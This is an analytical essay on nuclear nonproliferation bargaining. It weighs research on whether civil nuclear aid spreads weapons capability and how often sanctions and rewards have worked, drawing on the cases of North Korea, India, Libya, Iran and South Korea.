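Sanctions relief now seems to be a much weaker incentive for North Korea. In September 2025, Kim asked his parliament whether the country should denuclearize to avoid sanctions and answered "Never", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South urged to maintain sanctions as Trump aims for 'overwhelming' leverage* (2025). That November, American officials told South Korea to keep the sanctions as bargaining power because they believed relief was what Kim wanted most. Carnegie Endowment's *If Trump Wants to Meet Kim Again, He’s Got One Big Opportunity* (2025), however, quotes Kim saying he would talk if the United States dropped its demand for denuclearization and sought "genuine peaceful coexistence".

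Trump tried to arrange a meeting with Kim Jong Un around his trip to Asia in November 2026 and failed. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip*, says American officials discussed a declaration ending the Korean War and a statement calling for limits on nuclear and missile tests without demanding disarmament. They also considered opening liaison offices, which the two governments had first promised each other in 1994. North Korea set conditions that the United States would not accept. An American official denied that there had been a push for a summit, and the White House said its position on denuclearization had not changed.

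North Korea has a larger nuclear program to bargain with than it did in 2019 and less need for the rewards a deal would bring. Antena 3's *Întâlnirea care n-a mai avut loc*, a Romanian summary of the same report, reports an estimated arsenal of about 60 warheads, up from 20 to 30, and says that closer ties with Russia and stolen cryptocurrency have made the country less vulnerable to American pressure. Between mid-September and late October 2026, North Korea built another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, the IAEA's director general said in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). He relied on satellite images because no inspector has been there since 2009. He also reported that a light-water reactor there had been running since April, according to HeadTopics' *IAEA reports North Korea expands Yongbyon uranium enrichment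 plant* (2026).

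## Does sharing nuclear technology as a reward spread the means to build weapons?

The United States offered North Korea two power reactors, and the NPT promises help with civil nuclear technology to every member that agrees not to build nuclear weapons. But a weapons programme also needs reactors, trained engineers and enriched uranium. Civil nuclear assistance brought India closer to a bomb, though Taiwan and South Korea depended on imported reactor fuel, which helped stop them from building one.

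### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers share the civil uses of atomic energy through a new international agency. American officials already knew the risk in this offer, which became known as Atoms for Peace. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) describes a 1946 government report that concluded that atomic energy and atomic weapons required the same industry and technology.

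The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. In *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*, Brown (2012) describes its purpose as reducing governments' incentives to seek nuclear weapons. American officials also wanted other countries to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for diversion to weapons. In a 1957 report, the National Security Council said it expected American dominance in civil nuclear technology to make other countries more willing to accept them.

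Article IV of the NPT later made access to civil technology an "inalienable right" of members, to be enjoyed "without discrimination". The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so governments still disagree about whether the right covers them, and Iran says it does.

The IAEA delivers part of the promise through its technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice in fields from cancer treatment to nuclear power. *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford, 2018), by a senior State Department official, presented this help to developing countries as a benefit of the nonproliferation regime. But any IAEA member can apply, and Pakistan has received help without ever joining the NPT. So the programme is closer to unconditional aid than to a reward for giving up the bomb.

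Help from individual governments has not been closely tied to restraint either. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civil nuclear technology, and that states with a legal commitment against such weapons were less likely to. Suppliers mostly used nuclear deals to strengthen alliances and to court states that shared their enemies, often whether or not the recipients had made any promise about weapons.

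### India's test in 1974

In 1955 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so India did not need to import enriched fuel. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect it. India also built a plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel.

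On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. India could probably have eventually made the plutonium without Canada, since it later built a larger reactor of the same kind itself, but CIRUS must have saved it years.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India in 1976. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules, and from 1978 the United States would export only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. These rules addressed the gap that India had used, but India already had the reactor, the plant and the people. When American law stopped fuel supplies to India's power station at Tarapur,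 France took over the supply.

In July 2005 the United States agreed to let India buy nuclear fuel and reactor parts again, although India had kept its weapons and remained outside the NPT. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice called India a "natural partner", and American officials saw it as a counterweight to China. India had lost much of its nuclear trade for about three decades, a serious penalty, but the reversal suggested that a country important enough to the United States could regain that trade without giving up the bomb.

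### Do civil programmes lead to weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested whether India was typical by analysing more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann argues that such help creates expertise and a bureaucracy with an interest in using it, and makes a bomb seem more feasible.

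Suppliers also find it hard to tell what a buyer will do with the equipment. Fuhrmann's dissertation gives the example of the lithotripter, a hospital machine that breaks up kidney stones using a high-precision electronic switch. The same switch can detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq ordered several of these machines with 120 extra switches as "spare parts". Germany approved the machines, but the spare switches never arrived.

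Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation, which earlier studies had left out although it was the most widely available source of nuclear help. They too found a link between nuclear help and the pursuit of weapons. According to Miller, the link was with aid for the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, so it is not evidence against using IAEA money for cancer treatment.

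Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor disputed Fuhrmann's inference in *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's own research had linked proliferation to a narrower kind of help, namely enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

Reverse causation is a problem for Fuhrmann's argument. A government thinking about a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements first, to train its engineers and to have an innocent explanation for what it buys. The agreements would then come before the weapons programme even if they had done little to cause it. Fuhrmann's own finding that weapons-seekers receive more civil help supports this concern. Still, a government that already wants a bomb can use civil help to get one faster.

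Miller asked a narrower question, about countries with power reactors rather than those with nuclear agreements. He used yearly records for each country from 1954 to 2000 to estimate how often weapons programmes began. The table gives these estimates, as well as results on how such programmes fared and how the United States responded.

| Measure | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
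| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
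| Years of pursuing weapons in which the United States imposed nonproliferation sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The second row is weak evidence against civil programmes, because the percentages imply only about four weapons programmes in countries with reactors built or under construction. One of them was Iran's, which began after work on the country's reactor had stopped. When Miller controlled for wealth and industry, a country with a nuclear energy programme had about 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year as a country without one, a difference that was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity was a better predictor, since a country with a basic level of it had about seven times the odds of a country without.

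With so few cases, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Miller acknowledges its limited statistical power. His evidence against the idea that reactors commonly lead to bombs is stronger. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running when it began pursuing them, and scholars disagree about whether it wanted a bomb.

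Miller argues that an energy programme offers technical advantages to a government seeking a bomb but also creates political obstacles. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit the sites, intelligence agencies know where to look, and a government caught seeking a bomb can lose its fuel. The figures on intelligence and sanctions fit this argument, although the intelligence figures rely on declassified assessments, which may not be typical. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil cooperation may often hamper the growth of weapons capacity in developing countries.

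The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than 20 countries in his data signed one on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Such a country could gain training and contacts without coming to rely on foreign fuel for electricity. Fuhrmann's results are therefore a reason to worry about spreading skills, while Miller's suggest that a working power industry often brings enough outside pressure to offset the effect of those skills.

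### Sharing the electricity but not the bomb material

Suppliers have tried to provide nuclear power while keeping control of the steps that matter most for weapons. One way is to supply light-water reactors, the type promised to North Korea. These need enriched fuel, which most countries have to import. Operators also have to shut them down to change the fuel, so inspectors can more easily notice if someone removes fuel early to obtain plutonium better suited to weapons. Plutonium from normal operation is less suitable but still usable.

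In the 1960s the United States kept enriched uranium cheap to encourage countries to choose light-water reactors, which run on it. Sweden had planned to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its power programme. By 1963 its officials had worked out that light-water reactors made better financial sense than reactors using heavy water and natural uranium. But choosing them meant buying American fuel and accepting American inspections, which made a weapons programme harder. Most countries with nuclear power have since adopted light-water reactors, probably because they are a good way to make electricity. However, a country with light-water reactors can still make bomb material elsewhere, as India did while it had light-water reactors at Tarapur.

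A supplier can also take fuel back after use, so that the plutonium in it leaves the country. The Soviet Union did this with its allies, and in 2005 Iran agreed to return spent fuel from its Bushehr power station to Russia. But Iran continued to enrich uranium and refused a Russian offer to do all of its enrichment in Russia. It pointed out that it had invested in a French-led enrichment company in the 1970s and, after its revolution, never received the uranium it expected. This gave Iran a respectable argument for not relying on foreign suppliers, whatever its other motives.

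Fuel banks are meant to answer that argument by keeping a reserve of LEU for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. The IAEA's board approved one in 2010, with money from several governments and the American investor Warren Buffett. Kazakhstan agreed to host it at the Ulba plant, where the uranium removed in Project Sapphire had been stored. The bank received its uranium in 2019, enough to run one large reactor.

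Many developing countries suspected that the fuel bank would become a way to take away their right to enrich. The IAEA therefore does not ask users to give up enrichment, which made the bank easier to accept but means that it does not directly restrain enrichment. Countries with reliable commercial suppliers do not need the bank, and it does little for the hardest cases because countries with unresolved safeguards problems cannot use it.

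Banning enrichment outright has been harder. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it, but its members could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The Obama administration instead tried to write the restriction, known as the "Gold Standard," into some of its own cooperation agreements. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) lists it among several proposals of the time for limiting the spread of fuel-making plants.

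The United Arab Emirates accepted the ban in 2009 in return for American nuclear technology and equipment. It had no enrichment programme to give up and wanted to build power reactors quickly without alarming anyone. It could also reopen the terms if the United States gave another Middle Eastern country a better deal. Taiwan later accepted a ban too. Vietnam's 2014 agreement with the United States contains no binding ban, and Saudi Arabia and Jordan resisted one. These governments did not want to give up an option that the NPT leaves open, and they could approach other suppliers, such as Russia, that did not insist on a ban.

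### When does dependence restrain a government?

Taiwan is the clearest example of fuel supply working as leverage. In the 1970s it imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, and it was building reactors that would run on American fuel while secretly working towards a weapon. The United States demanded that it stop the weapons work. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada similarly threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant.

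Both countries also relied on the United States for their defence, and American officials threatened that protection too, so fuel was only part of the pressure. Miller calls such friendly countries easy cases for his argument. A country without American protection would have less to lose.

France avoided dependence by choosing reactors that produced plutonium well suited to weapons and needed no foreign fuel. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant, then made highly enriched uranium for weapons there. It faced sanctions, but these were also a response to apartheid, and its leaders concluded that ending the weapons programme would not lift them. The threat of losing nuclear trade therefore gave South Africa little reason to stop.

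The kind of help a supplier gives matters more than whether the project is called civil. Fuel runs out and has to be bought again, but an enrichment plant or an engineer's training stays useful after the supplier leaves. Dependence on fuel restrains a recipient only if it has no other seller and believes the supplier would cut it off. In the late 1970s the United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan over their nuclear programmes, then waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more important. Both countries went on to build nuclear arsenals.

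## How often have rewards worked?

Scholars have estimated how often threats succeed in international disputes, but there seems to be no comparable figure for rewards in nuclear bargaining. Studies that compare the two mostly find that rewards, or rewards combined with pressure, work better than threats alone. However, these studies cover few cases, and one may attribute a success to rewards that another attributes to threats.

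### The record of threats and sanctions

Threats usually fail. Pauly cites three counts of American threats, with success rates of 18, 29 and 31 per cent. In another count, threats by stronger states in general forced a change of behaviour 36 per cent of the time.

These figures cover disputes of all kinds. Pauly identifies at least 21 cases of states threatening sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If six of the 21 had succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 14 to 50 per cent.

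Bekaj estimates in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation* (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, October 2025) that nuclear sanctions succeed 20 to 30 per cent of the time when used alone. Bekaj counts Libya and South Africa as successes and Iran as ambiguous, and says Iraq and Syria stopped their nuclear programmes only after military intervention.

Two successes at that rate imply only seven to ten sanctioned states, so reclassifying one state changes the rate considerably. Pauly counts South Africa as a failure of outside pressure and argues that its leaders dismantled their weapons to keep them from a Black-majority government. If South Africa were counted as a failure, Bekaj's rate would fall to between 10 and 14 per cent. If South Africa remained a success and Iran were counted as one too, the rate would rise to between 30 and 43 per cent.

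### The governments that never started

A policy can also work despite a low success rate. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions rarely stop a nuclear weapons programme already running but deter other governments from starting one. The threat became believable in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began imposing sanctions regularly. From then on, governments that depended on American trade or protection had good reason not to start a programme. The governments that still started one had less to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed.

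Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives in. The recorded success rate is 20 per cent, although sanctions or the threat of them stopped 16 of the 20.

Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions episodes, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. The timing alone would not prove much, because the main nuclear exporters also tightened their rules in the late 1970s. But the argument also implies that the states most dependent on the United States would be the ones to hold back, which makes it easier to test. South Korea and Taiwan fit this prediction, although both had begun weapons work before they gave way.

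Mattiacci and Jones (2016) found a similar pattern for the nonproliferation regime as a whole. According to the abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative, it discourages states from starting a weapons programme but makes states that already have one less likely to reverse course. Selection could explain part of this too, since a government that starts a programme despite the NPT is probably more determined than most.

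### What have studies of rewards found?

In *Empirical trends in sanctions and positive inducements in nonproliferation* (2012), a chapter in the Solingen volume, Reynolds and Wan counted the sanctions and rewards that governments and international organisations used against nuclear proliferation between 1990 and 2009. The main targets were Libya, Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The count records which measures were tried, so it cannot give a success rate by itself. It also concentrates on hard cases, since only Libya, of these four, gave up its programme in a negotiated exchange.

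*Nuclear Bargaining* (Reardon 2010), a dissertation, compares American bargaining with South Korea, North Korea and Libya to examine whether rewards or punishments do more to prevent or reverse proliferation. Reardon concludes that rewards succeeded in all three cases, while threats and sanctions succeeded only with South Korea, an American ally, and led to escalation with the two adversaries. Three cases cannot establish a general success rate, and Reardon says only that the results justify a broader test.

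Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, provides a broader test, covering all states that engaged in nuclear weapons activity. Mehta follows them over time to see whether political, military and economic rewards, or economic and military punishments, made them more likely to stop. The results support using rewards and sanctions together while military force remains possible, but they don't support replacing pressure with rewards. Mehta acknowledges that the number of cases is small.

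Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* gives the most detailed comparison, covering ten policies between 1945 and 2012. Petrovics measures the size of a state's enrichment and reprocessing plants each year, scoring each plant from one point for a laboratory to three for a commercial plant. A fall in the score counts as a roll-back and a rise as an expansion. The table shows how often roll-backs and expansions followed, as a percentage of country-years (one country in one year) with and without each policy.

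| Policy the state faced | Roll-back with it | Roll-back without it | Expansion with it | Expansion without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 12.2% | 5.1% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| Limited defence agreement, such as a promise not to attack | 13.7% | 6.3% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Foreign aid | 5.9% | 9.2% | 12.7% | 15.7% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 6.3% | 9.1% | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Military threat | 7.7% | 8.1% | 23.1% | 14.4% |

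Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation encourages roll-back, while coercion risks making states build more. The table partly supports this. Roll-back was more than twice as common in years with a nuclear or limited defence agreement, but less common in years with foreign aid. The figures for military threats come from only 26 country-years, six of which led to an expansion.

Petrovics then estimated the effect of each policy, controlling for the other policies and the period. A nuclear cooperation agreement raised the odds of a roll-back by about 80 per cent, while limited defence agreements and aid had no statistically clear effect. Being the target in a military dispute almost tripled the odds of a roll-back, more than any reward did, but it also nearly doubled the odds of an expansion. Nuclear sanctions had no clear effect either way. These estimates support one kind of reward and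 suggest that force is risky, but they give little support to the stronger claim that sanctions backfire.

The newer work argues for combining the two approaches. In *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, Davenport (2025) reviews a book edited by Bekaj and Peter Wallensteen, in which David Cortright and Thomas Biersteker recommend combining sanctions aimed at decision-makers with engagement and incentives. Dogukan Cansin Karakus argues that a similar American mix influenced West Germany's decision to join the NPT in 1969.

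George Lopez, another contributor, argues that sanctions are most likely to change a state's behaviour in their first two and a half years. Libya was an exception, since it gave up its programme more than a decade after the UN first imposed sanctions. In a separate policy brief, *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Wallensteen and Bekaj (2025) also advise those imposing sanctions to pair them with rewards. But their book acknowledges that more research is needed on the use of rewards and on the order in which to use rewards and sanctions.

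### Who gets offered a reward?

Most states that begin work on nuclear weapons stop anyway. In an earlier dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, Mehta found that nearly three times as many states had stopped since 1945 as had kept their programmes. Suppose a sender picked eight of these states at random and offered them rewards that had no effect. About six would stop, and the sender could claim a success rate of 75 per cent.

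Rewards look better than they are when compared with sanctions, because governments use the two in different cases. A government is more likely to offer a reward when it thinks the other side may accept, since a refusal is embarrassing at home. Ukraine, for example, had reason to accept a deal because its warheads were losing their value. Governments tend to impose sanctions on hostile states that have already refused to stop.

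In an appendix, Petrovics reduced this problem by comparing each state with itself, in years with and without a given policy. The estimated effect of a nuclear cooperation agreement fell from 80 per cent higher odds of a roll-back to about 50 per cent, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimates for most other policies were also unclear. Petrovics replies that splitting a small sample this way leaves too little data to detect real effects, and that it is implausible that no policy matters. That defence is reasonable, but the main result then depends on comparing different states, which may have differed from the start in how much they wanted a bomb.

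The sample is also a problem because it includes the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Petrovics lists 103 years in which a state rolled back its plants, and these five account for 58 of them. The percentages in the table above work out to 77 roll-backs. Other states account for only 45 of the 103, so at least 32 of the 77 must have happened in the five. When the United States closed an old plutonium plant, it probably did so because it had enough plutonium, not because another government had rewarded it. The five also signed many civil nuclear agreements, so they may account for some of the link between such agreements and roll-back.

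### Was it the reward or the threat?

States rarely offer a reward without also using sanctions or threats. Libya announced its decision to give up its nuclear weapons program after many years of sanctions and nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Reardon credits the rewards and says the sanctions were ineffective. Bekaj counts Libya as a success for sanctions. Pauly calls it successful coercion and says the threats worked because the United States and Britain also convinced Gaddafi that they would not punish him if he complied. A simple tally of these studies would count Libya as a success for both rewards and threats.

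Scholars also disagree about what counts as a reward. Baldwin's definition can include sanctions relief, whereas Pauly treats relief as the end of a punishment, which is part of what anyone making a threat promises. Pauly's definition would exclude most of what Libya received in 2004 and Iran in 2016, but would still include reactors, fuel and aid.

Iran's partial retreat in 2003 is another disputed case. Petrovics attributes the temporary closure of nuclear facilities to talks with Britain, France and Germany, and notes that Iran resumed work in 2005 when the talks broke down. Pauly attributes Iran's retreat from work on the weapon itself to the military threat after the United States invaded Iraq. The two explanations could both be right. Iran may have wanted a deal because it was afraid, and chosen to stop the activities that Europe was offering to reward it for stopping.

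The order of events within a single case can sometimes separate the effect of a reward from that of a threat better than statistics can. Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles in the summer of 1993, soon after American officials made aid conditional on that step rather than on a vote in Ukraine's parliament. Other pressures on Ukraine had not obviously changed in those weeks, so the new offer is a good candidate for the cause. Ukraine still had other reasons to cooperate, and cases this clear are rare.

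### Two ways to score North Korea

How often rewards succeed also depends on how a researcher defines success. Reardon, for example, counts the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea as one of three successes.

| Definition of success | What North Korea did | Result | Reardon's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target makes the main concession it agreed to | Stopped producing plutonium from 1994 until the end of 2002 | Success | 3 of 3 |
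| The target permanently gives up its weapons programme | Kept its fuel rods, pursued enrichment and tested a device in 2006 | Failure | 2 of 3 |

Both scores are defensible. Eight years without new plutonium was worth a lot to the United States and its allies, but a government that expected the agreement to end the danger for good would have been disappointed. The choice of whether to count partial success also affects the figures for punishment, because Pauly counts partial concessions as successful coercion. A success rate for threats that includes partial concessions is not comparable to a success rate for rewards that includes only complete disarmament.

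Petrovics argues against judging policies only by whether a state eventually disarms, since a programme can last for decades and face many different policies. Measuring yearly changes in nuclear plants avoids that problem but misses some of the largest concessions. Petrovics records no roll-back years for Ukraine, Kazakhstan or Belarus, which sent thousands of warheads to Russia, because those transfers did not reduce the number or size of their enrichment and reprocessing plants.

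Whether a reward appears to have worked also depends on the date of the assessment. Mehta's 2020 book describes the 2015 nuclear deal as Iran's decision to renounce its nuclear ambitions, but by June 2026 the United States was again offering sanctions relief to limit Iran's programme.

Mattiacci and Jones found that latency, the ability to build a weapon within a known time, makes states more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons but also more likely to reverse course. They argue that states give up a programme more readily when it would be easier to restart. Some of the reversals that researchers count as successes may therefore be temporary.

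### Do rewards have hidden effects of their own?

Rewards may have unseen successes, like those Miller attributes to sanctions. A government may never start a weapons programme because it values the trade, protection or nuclear technology it gets by not seeking weapons. Any study that begins with states already working on weapons, such as Mehta's, would leave it out. Petrovics cites research by Rebecca Gibbons (2019) suggesting that civil nuclear agreements discourage states from starting weapons programmes, although Fuhrmann found the opposite.

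Even if researchers could find these governments, they would have trouble classifying them. A state that relies on American trade or protection may decide against a nuclear weapons program because it fears losing them. Miller would count that as deterrence by the threat of sanctions, but someone studying rewards could count it as a success for the trade and protection.

Rewards might also create moral hazard. If the United States rewards one country for stopping its nuclear programme, another may start or continue one in order to be rewarded too. Reardon discusses this together with extortion, in which a target creates a problem so that it can demand a reward for solving it. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, studies how states bargain with nuclear technology and why some have the technical capacity to make weapons for long periods without making them. One possible reason is that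 an unfinished programme gives them leverage in negotiations.

Threats do not carry this risk, because a government that gives up its plans out of fear receives no payment that others might seek. But there is little sign that rewards have led many other governments to try for the same. Using data that run to 2000, Miller describes a decline after the late 1970s in the rate at which states pursued nuclear weapons. By 2000, other governments had been able to watch the payments to Ukraine and North Korea for six years. If those payments had encouraged many governments to start weapons programmes, the rate should have risen. Six years may be too short to see the effect, though, and the figures would not include a government that stopped short of a weapons programme but kept its enrichment plants in the hope of being paid to give them up.

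## Why do rewards persuade some governments and not others?

In the late 1980s the United States tried to win over Iraq with loans, intelligence and diplomatic recognition, but Iraq kept its weapons programmes. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 for trade and recognition. Political scientists explain such differences by how secure the government feels at home, who in the country would profit from the reward, what the reward is tied to, and whether anyone else could supply it.

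### A government that needs new supporters

In *The Logic of Positive Engagement*, Nincic (2006) distinguishes "trading carrots", which are rewards exchanged for a single concession, from "catalytic carrots", which change what a regime wants. A trading carrot works only if the target values the reward more than what it gives up and both sides can deliver.

A catalytic carrot works more slowly, through the target's domestic politics. A government can use foreign hostility to rally the public and to call its opponents foreign agents. An offer of trade or recognition makes that harder. If trade then grows, firms that need foreign markets gain money and influence. The government comes to depend on their support, and they press it to stay on good terms with other countries.

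Nincic expects both kinds of reward to work best in an "unstable equilibrium", when a government's old supporters can no longer keep it safe but its opponents are not yet strong enough to overthrow it. Such a government is looking for new supporters, and a reward can help it win them.

Libya and Iraq suggest that rewards matter more to leaders whose hold on power is weak. In the 1970s Gaddafi could buy goodwill with oil money, but by the late 1980s the oil market had collapsed and unemployment had reached about 30 per cent. By 2000 there were reports of frequent clashes with Islamists and rumours of attempted coups. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, faced little credible opposition in the 1980s. The $1.1 billion in American credit guarantees that Iraq received in both 1988 and 1989 therefore made little difference to his survival, and he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

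Iraq is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The United States began to release the credit in conditional instalments only after 1989, so for most of this period Iraq did not have to choose between the money and its weapons. Signs of weakness are also easy to find in a government after it has conceded. Nincic lists Iran under President Ahmadinejad among the unstable cases, but also says that his conservative government was more stable than the divided one before it.

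Later events also weakened the claim that rewards changed what Libya wanted. In 2006 Nincic saw a new determination in Libya to respect human rights, but five years later Gaddafi was fighting a civil war against his own people. The rewards may have persuaded Libya to give up the weapons without changing the regime much.

North Korea does not fit the theory. Nincic finds no rising commercial class there that the leadership needed to court, yet in 1994 the government froze its plutonium production in return for oil and reactors. A desperate economy may be enough to persuade a government to accept a single deal.

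### Who gains from trade, and who from isolation?

Solingen looks at how rewards and sanctions affect different groups inside the target country. Exporters, and officials who want foreign investment, lose from sanctions and so value relief. Protected state industries, smugglers and parts of the military may benefit from isolation, and relief would bring them competition or smaller budgets. The same offer can therefore reward one governing coalition and threaten another.

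In the IGCC interview *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2012), Solingen says the governments most often targeted with sanctions and offers are also the hardest to persuade. These are inward-looking governments, which are targeted most because they account for most of the recent breaches of nonproliferation commitments. Most are autocracies, which can shift the burden of sanctions onto the population.

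Iran's underground economy grew to between 25 and 40 per cent of all economic activity, and American trade sanctions strengthened the well-connected dealers whom Iranians called the "Trade Mafia". In 1995 President Rafsanjani arranged for the American oil company Conoco to develop offshore fields in a deal worth billions of dollars, but President Clinton blocked it under pressure from Congress. Nincic considers this a missed chance to strengthen Iranians who cared more about the economy than about the revolution.

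Nobody can know whether the Conoco deal would have had that effect. After the sanctions relief of 2016, foreign investors tended to deal with conglomerates backed by the Iranian state, which is one reason to doubt it. A sender that lifts a trade ban has little control over who in the target country gets the business.

Libya is a harder case for Solingen's argument. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the private sector, so there were few merchants to press for relief. Nincic's explanation is that Libya also lacked a strong group with an interest in isolation, because Gaddafi had not tolerated large-scale corruption. If that is right, whether people profit from sanctions may matter as much as whether they profit from trade. Solingen accepts that even inward-looking regimes like Libya's can respond to the right combination of rewards and pressure.

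### What is the reward tied to?

Reardon treats both rewards and sanctions as "issue linkage", which means tying something the sender controls, such as trade, to a demand about something else, such as a reactor. For a linkage to work, the reward must be worth more to the target than what it gives up by complying. The target must also believe that complying will not give a rival an advantage later, and that the sender is not extorting it.

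Fear of rivals can make a government resist even a generous offer. North Korea wanted light-water reactors but was reluctant to let South Korea play a central role in supplying them, because South Korea might later use the reactors as leverage. It also resisted inspections of its past plutonium work, which might have shown that it had too little plutonium for a bomb. Its enemies would then have had less to fear in attacking it and less reason to offer it rewards.

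Reardon expects a reward to work better when it also reduces the target's need for a weapon. North Korea accepted IAEA safeguards in 1992, after the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea and cancelled that year's joint military exercise. Unlike a payment, these steps made North Korea safer, which partly offset the risk of letting inspectors in.

Domestic politics also affects whether rewards work. Reardon assumes that officials in any government disagree about the nuclear programme, and that a good offer gives more influence to those who favour a deal, while threats help their opponents. In an account Nincic cites, reformers in North Korea wanted foreign investment, but fear of the nuclear programme was keeping investors away. The reformers forced a showdown in the ruling party's Central Committee and won approval for inspections. Outsiders can hardly check this account,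 but if it is accurate, rewards can strengthen a faction even in a very closed state.

South Korea in 1975 fits less well. The United States wanted it to cancel the purchase of a reprocessing plant, and during the talks South Korea asked for $1.5 billion in loans for its conventional forces. According to *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999), the United States refused and threatened to cut off nuclear finance and military aid instead. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976.

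Reardon nevertheless counts South Korea as a success for rewards, pointing to firmer American defence guarantees and to troops that stayed despite plans to withdraw them. He and Drezner disagree partly because Drezner is explaining one decision, while Reardon covers the 1970s more broadly. Guarantees may well have helped keep South Korea from building a bomb, but a threat seems the more likely reason it cancelled the plant.

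### Could the target get it elsewhere?

In the volume edited by Solingen, Arthur Stein asks who has enough market power to make an offer matter. A sender has market power when the target cannot easily get the same thing from another supplier.

South Korea's dependence on American nuclear technology would have made a promise of supply valuable, although the United States used that dependence to threaten it. South Korea imported more than half its energy, and after the oil shock of 1973 its reserves fell to two weeks' supply. It planned to generate more than 60 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power by 2000, and the United States dominated the market for nuclear technology. About $500 million in American loans and guarantees was also at stake. Drezner puts the immediate cost of losing American support at 3.4 per cent of South Korea's national income, and thinks the real cost would have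 been much higher because there was no comparable supplier.

Market power may also help explain why North Korea was more interested in American offers in 1994 than in 2026. In the early 1990s China and the Soviet Union stopped trading with North Korea on favourable terms and demanded hard currency. North Korea then had few alternatives to the oil and reactors that the United States arranged. By 2026 it had closer ties with Russia and income from stolen cryptocurrency.

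A powerful sender usually has more to offer an adversary than to take away. In 1993, the United States had almost no trade with North Korea to cut off, but it could offer to start trading. This is one of Reardon's main reasons for recommending rewards for adversaries.

The contrast between reactor fuel and enrichment plants applies to other goods too. Nincic cites work by Eileen Crumm showing that consumable goods keep their value as rewards, while equipment that lets the target produce its own supply has the least lasting effect.

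But market power does not guarantee that the target wants the reward enough to comply. In 2005 the European Union used the prospect of World Trade Organization membership to seek a permanent halt to Iranian enrichment. No rival supplier could offer membership, yet Iran resumed its nuclear work. Nincic thinks the reward must have seemed trivial compared with a programme that many Iranians saw as a source of security and national pride.

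### Do rewards teach governments to start programmes?

The most serious objection to rewards is moral hazard, the risk that governments will threaten to break the rules in order to be rewarded for keeping them. North Korea is the obvious example. It joined the NPT after the Soviet Union offered it four light-water reactors in the mid-1980s for doing so. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. Over the next eighteen months it repeatedly signalled that it would stay, and dismantle its weapons programme, in return for reactors and trade. The United States then promised to arrange two reactors.

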